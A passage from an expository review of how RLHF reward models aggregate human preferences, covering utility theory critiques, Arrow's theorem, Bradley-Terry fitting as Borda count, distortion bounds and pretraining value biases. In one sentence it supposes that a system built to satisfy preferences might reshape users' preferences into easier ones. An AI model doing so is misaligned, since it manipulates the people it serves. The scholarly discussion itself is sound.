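$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{4}{5} = \tfrac{8}{45}.$$

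A proper test needs the annotator to judge each pair several times, to find out whether she favours A over C more often than not. An ordinary preference dataset cannot be used for this test because each annotator sees a pair only once.

### From stable preferences to values

Even steady preferences might be the wrong thing to measure. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue this at length in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call the dominant approach "preferentist" and divide it into four theses, the last about combining many people's preferences. They refer readers to Lambert and colleagues on the confusion over what a reward represents.

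Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the thesis that people roughly maximise a utility function. They argue that human errors are systematic and that some values have no common measure. Their example is a choice between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. A person may neither prefer one nor find them equally good. Improving one option slightly, say by adding a little money, would decide the matter for someone who was indifferent, but it may leave this person as torn as before. Her preferences are then incomplete, and no utility function can represent them, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Annotation forms do not distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 judgements were ties, and "about the same" could have meant either.

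An annotator's preference also shows which answer she thought was better, but not whether she found it more honest, kinder or funnier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in stages, where a person judges the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where she can, and only then chooses. A system that learned these values could apply them to new cases in ways she would endorse.

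Another thesis is that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended this in 2022 with a "money pump", a series of trades that leaves an irrational person worse off. Someone who cannot rank A against B, or B against a slightly worse version of A, might swap A for B, then B for the worse A. In 2023 Elliott Thornley answered that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with Thornley. If they are right, an annotator who cannot rank two answers is not irrational, and a form that makes her pick one creates a preference she did not have. They add that utility theory does not judge what people want, so even a bigot can satisfy all four axioms if his preferences are consistent.

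The thesis most relevant to chatbots is that an AI system is aligned with a person when it satisfies her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences depend on context and on other people, and that addiction or oppression can shape them. A system designed to satisfy preferences might also change them into ones easier to satisfy. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade off comfort against time, but reject such rewards as the goal for an assistant that helps someone with everything over many years.

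They propose instead to align each system with standards that suit its social role. A good assistant, for instance, admits uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person and refuses to harm others. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Developers ask annotators which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would like for themselves, so the choices are evidence about a standard. This reading weakens the objection to Presumption 3, because comparisons no longer have to be the basis of human values. It also makes it more important to state what a preference model should encode, as Lambert and colleagues request.

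Developers have often left that standard vague. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024), which cites the 2023 paper on whose values a model learns, criticises the common goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Asking which of two answers is less harmful produces a winner even when both are harmful. Paid annotators also have a reason to choose what they think their employer wants, and if they do, even consistent choices measure their guesses about the employer's values.

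Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to replace bare preferences with "thick models of value" that record what people care about and why. A preference for career over relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. Economists have tried to correct preferences for addiction or missing information, but Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding what to correct already requires a view of what is good for people. In one of their examples, an assistant asked about health works out that the user wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. They describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, so nobody yet knows whether it would capture values more reliably than annotators' comparisons do.

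### How alignment researchers use the word

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to see how common the preferentist approach is. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences to represent values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

Smart and colleagues' sample favours this result, because papers that build on RLHF usually use methods that maximise a learned reward. They started from four influential papers on RLHF and related methods, gathered 576 papers that cited them between 2016 and 2024, and kept 94 after sorting by citations and checking relevance. They call the 87% figure unsurprising.

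Two of the five readers assessed each paper, and they often disagreed. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen figures in their table average 70%. Readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.22. Kappa was 0.47 for whether values meant preferences or principles, and 0.37 for utility maximisation. The 79% is therefore a rough estimate. The survey supports Lambert and colleagues' account of how the field works, but a paper can leave values undefined and still use a method that serves people well.

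### The case for using preferences anyway

Stuart Russell defends preference-based alignment in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences, stay uncertain about what these are, and treat people's behaviour as evidence. He also discusses changing preferences and the difficulty of inferring them, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. If choices are only evidence, an annotator who changes her mind has supplied weak evidence, and the method can allow for that. However, Russell's defence does not fully extend to RLHF, because an ordinary reward model does not track its own uncertainty. It gives each answer a single score, which does not show how well the training data supports it.

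Standards based on social roles also depend on human judgement. Someone has to decide what a good assistant does when a user asks for help with a plan that looks unwise, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave such decisions to society as a whole. Developers would still need people to judge whether particular answers met the standard, and those people could be as inconsistent about what is "appropriate for an assistant" as they are about which answer is "better".

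## What one reward model makes of many people's preferences

Developers usually pool their annotators' comparisons, without recording who made which choice, and fit one reward model to them. Lambert and colleagues list the presumptions that one model can represent many people (Presumption 4), that only the collected comparisons shape it (Presumption 5), and that RLHF extracts preferences uniformly (Presumption 6). Pooling causes problems even when every annotator has stable preferences and reports them accurately.

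### Arrow's theorem and Harsanyi's way round it

In 1950 Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. Suppose a finite group of at least two people rank at least three options. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: for every possible combination of individual rankings, the rule returns a complete and transitive group ranking.
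- Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
- No dictator: there is no single person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

A reward model's scores are numbers, so its ranking of answers is always transitive. No single annotator dictates that ranking. If the ranking also preserves unanimous preferences, it must violate independence, which means the order of two answers will sometimes depend on what people think of a third.

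Arrow's rules use only the order of each person's preferences. John Harsanyi used their strength as well. In 1955 he assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, up to a constant:

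$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x).$$

A sum of people's utilities can favour an option that helps a few people a lot and harms many people a little. But the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so someone still has to decide how much of one person's gain makes up for another's loss.

Pairwise choices give no basis for that decision. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income US students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and each lose one unit of utility by reading about it, while the other 20% each gain ten. Showing the information raises average utility by 1.2. If the 20% gained only two units each, it would lower the average by 0.4. In both cases 80% of users prefer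 not to see the information, so the comparisons are the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Asking each person for more comparisons would help. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report that one comparison from each annotator is not enough to work out which kinds of preference exist in a population and how common each is, but that two can be enough under certain assumptions.

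### The voting rule in the Bradley-Terry model

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that the standard method, fitting a Bradley-Terry model, ranks answers by Borda count when the data mix different people's preferences. This voting rule scores each answer by how often it beats the others across everyone's comparisons. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, unrestricted score for each answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that the underlying identity goes back to Zermelo's work on tournaments.

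The reason is simple. At the lowest possible loss, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b).$$

Raising $r_a$ raises every term on the left, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red beats green 5–0 and loses to blue 2–3, so it has seven wins in total. Blue has six and green has two. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives scores of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

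| Comparison | Share of the group | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The model gets the majority's favourite wrong, and more data from the same five people would not correct the error. Blue would win 3–2 without green, so this is the failure of independence that Arrow's theorem predicts.

It is less clear whether red is a bad choice. Everyone ranks it first or second, whereas two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, which a company might want from a chatbot that serves everybody. Critics usually object that Borda count rewards bland answers over ones that some people love and others dislike.

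The rule's sensitivity to which answers happen to be in the data is harder to defend. If navy is added to the example and everyone ranks it just below blue, blue has eleven wins and red has nine. Blue now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about red or blue. Near-copies like this are common because language models often produce several paraphrases of the same answer. Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the original example, the three people who like blue could make it win by claiming to prefer green to red.

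Training then magnifies small differences in score. Suppose the starting model answers "red" and "blue" equally often, and the penalty for drifting from that model has weight $\beta = 0.1$. The formula for the best model implies that the trained model answers "red" more than twenty times as often as "blue", even though 60% of the group prefer blue.

Presumption 6 is therefore true only in a narrow sense. Each comparison counts equally in the loss, but a strong preference counts no more than a weak one, and training does not reproduce the group's preferences in proportion. Presumption 4 holds in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the model ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average behave like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. The presumption can fail when some people care intensely about particular answers, as in the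 Pell Grant case.

The same problem arises when annotators follow different instructions. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot, each with a safe reply and a harmful one. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of cases, one trained only on helpfulness did so in 52.4%, and one trained on both did so in 25.1%. They then trained a model to give each answer a range of scores and judged answers by the low end of the range. This reduced the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

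### How much average utility RLHF can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost by pooling people's preferences. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. They assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A number $\eta$ sets how closely choices follow utility. At $\eta = 5$, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time.

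If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

At $\eta = 5$, $D(\eta)$ is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than 39% of the best average utility. Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF without a penalty on drift has a distortion of at most $D(\eta)^2$, or about 6.4, which guarantees only 16% of that utility. For large $\eta$, this form of RLHF has a worst-case distortion of at least about $\eta$, twice the unavoidable minimum.

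Keeping the model close to its starting point can make distortion much worse, so that it grows exponentially in $\eta$. In the example behind this result, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer C that the starting model almost never writes. The scores of A and B therefore depend mostly on how each does against C, and hardly at all on how they compare with each other. Because the trained model has to stay near its starting point, it can only choose between A and B, and may choose the much worse one.

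These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not estimate how much utility real chatbots lose. The exponential result also assumes comparison data very different from the starting model's own answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match, which is roughly the case when developers collect comparisons on that model's output.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion in all these settings. It trains a model to give answers that do at least as well as any rival model's in head-to-head votes. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that it approximates a voting rule called maximal lotteries. In the colour example, that rule always picks blue. If three people's rankings formed a cycle, it would pick each colour a third of the time, whereas a reward model would have to score the colours equally or favour one arbitrarily.

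### When the model overrules everyone

A Bradley-Terry model that can score each answer independently satisfies the Pareto condition, which means that it scores A above B whenever everyone prefers A to B. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that the best-fitting model can violate this condition when the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Their result covers a broad class of loss functions, including the standard one. Such a model can also fail majority consistency, which means that its ranking may differ from the majority's even when the majority's choices on every pair form a coherent ranking that the model could represent.

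Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the Pareto failure with a single voter. Their example has two unnamed features, which could be detail and politeness. The voter cares mostly about politeness and a little about detail. She prefers answer A to answer B because A is much more detailed and equally polite. She also prefers answer C to B, because C is very slightly more polite and only very slightly less detailed. If the total weight on the two features is limited, training puts nearly all of it on detail, because the large difference between A and B affects the loss most. The model then ranks C below B, even though the only voter prefers C. With several voters, the same failure can happen without an explicit limit, because their disagreements restrain the weights in a similar way.

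Large reward models are far more flexible than weighted sums of fixed features. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the Pareto failure can also occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks, so some added flexibility doesn't rule it out. These proofs don't show how often the failure happens in practice. Complete agreement on a pair is also rare when there are many annotators, so the Pareto condition seldom applies.

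### Repairs and an open choice of rule

Some of these failures have remedies. Ge and colleagues found that training on the majority's verdict for each pair restores majority consistency, though not the Pareto condition. They also designed a voting rule that satisfies both. Hollender and Kraiczy kept the usual loss but changed the data, and recovered the Pareto condition for weighted-sum models when the comparisons cover all directions of difference between answers evenly and the differences are equally large. Majority consistency can still fail even then. For near-copies, Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others that changes the loss to give less weight to answers with many others close to them. Developers must still decide when two answers count as close.

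Another reply is that the theorists assumed the wrong kind of data. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF satisfies majority consistency if a single annotator labels each comparison, as often happens. This weakens the objection to the fitting method but not the one to Presumption 4, because a single label may not match the majority of the population. In the colour example, an annotator drawn at random from the five people would choose red over blue 40% of the time.

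Arrow's theorem applies to every rule that produces a ranking from rankings alone, so anyone who uses such a rule must choose which of the theorem's conditions to give up. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, including Lambert, therefore proposed that developers use social choice theory to decide openly whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. For example, several people could rank the same answers, and a voting rule chosen in advance could merge their rankings before anyone trains a reward model. This makes the criticism in "Entangled Preferences" more precise, because a developer who fits a Bradley-Terry model by habit has chosen Borda count without noticing, when they could have chosen it deliberately and defended it.

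Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that some conditions from voting theory, such as electing any option that most voters rank first, have no clear counterpart when the output is a set of scores rather than a winner.

### Values from the base model

Presumption 5 is the easiest of the three to test by experiment. Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, so its scores might reflect that model's earlier training as well as the annotators' choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts, half asking for something good, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half for something bad. They ranked every possible one-word reply by its score, then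 looked up the ranks of 263 words that psychologists had classified as expressing agency, such as "success", or communion, such as "love".

For the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the negative prompts. The averages differed by about four tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The difference is relative, because communion words outnumbered agency words even among the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring words, by 3.7 to 2.3 on average. For the Gemma-based models, the figures were 5 and 0.

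Those ten models had different developers and data, so the comparison alone could not isolate the cause. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings, and the gap appeared again. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. They found the same difference in the original language models, before any reward training. In all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma model, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love".

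More data reduced the effect. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the difference between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared at roughly 100,000. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models from another team still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

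Presumption 5 is therefore false as a general claim. The controlled runs are strong evidence against it because only the base model varied, and they show that a developer who picks a base model for its performance also picks some of its values. But the runs cover only small models, one-word replies and one pair of values, so they don't show how different two finished chatbots would be.

### What the benchmarks measure

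In 2024, Lambert, Zick and other researchers released RewardBench, a public benchmark much like the one the 2023 paper had proposed, with categories such as chat, reasoning and safety. RewardBench 2, which Saumya Malik, Lambert and others released in 2025, is harder. In most of its tests, the model has to pick one correct answer out of four instead of two, so guessing succeeds only 25% of the time. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original.

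Both benchmarks made it possible to compare open reward models, but they measure accuracy on questions where the benchmark's makers have already decided which answer is better. They do not measure which answer a model scores higher when people disagree. Christian and colleagues chose their ten models from the top of RewardBench's ranking and found that models with similar scores could differ in their values. Their method uses each model to score every word in its vocabulary. This comes closer to the search for unexpectedly high-scoring text that Lambert and colleagues wanted, but it works only on reward models that developers have released.

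### Training without a reward model or human labels

Direct preference optimisation removes the separate reward model but keeps the pooling. It treats the change in an answer's probability as its score,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and fits these scores to the comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. In the idealised setting of Gölz and colleagues, the result is the same model as RLHF produces, with the same distortion. Dong and colleagues likewise found that cycles in the pooled preferences limit both methods. Presumptions 4 and 6 therefore face the same objections. Anyone who has both the trained model and the starting model can still calculate the scores, so the values are not beyond inspection, but a user of a closed chatbot has neither.

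AI-written labels change more because they replace the annotators. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model compares answers according to written principles. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter, which makes the Pareto condition more relevant because unanimity is far more common among three principles than among a thousand people. If one answer is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, a reward model that scores it lower is plainly wrong.

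Under this method, people still disagree, but now about which principles to choose and, as Halpern and colleagues note, what to do when those principles conflict. AI labels may also strengthen the objection to Presumption 5. If pretraining can bias a reward model towards "Freedom" or "Love", it could also bias the model that writes the labels, and collecting more of its labels would then reinforce the bias instead of diluting it.
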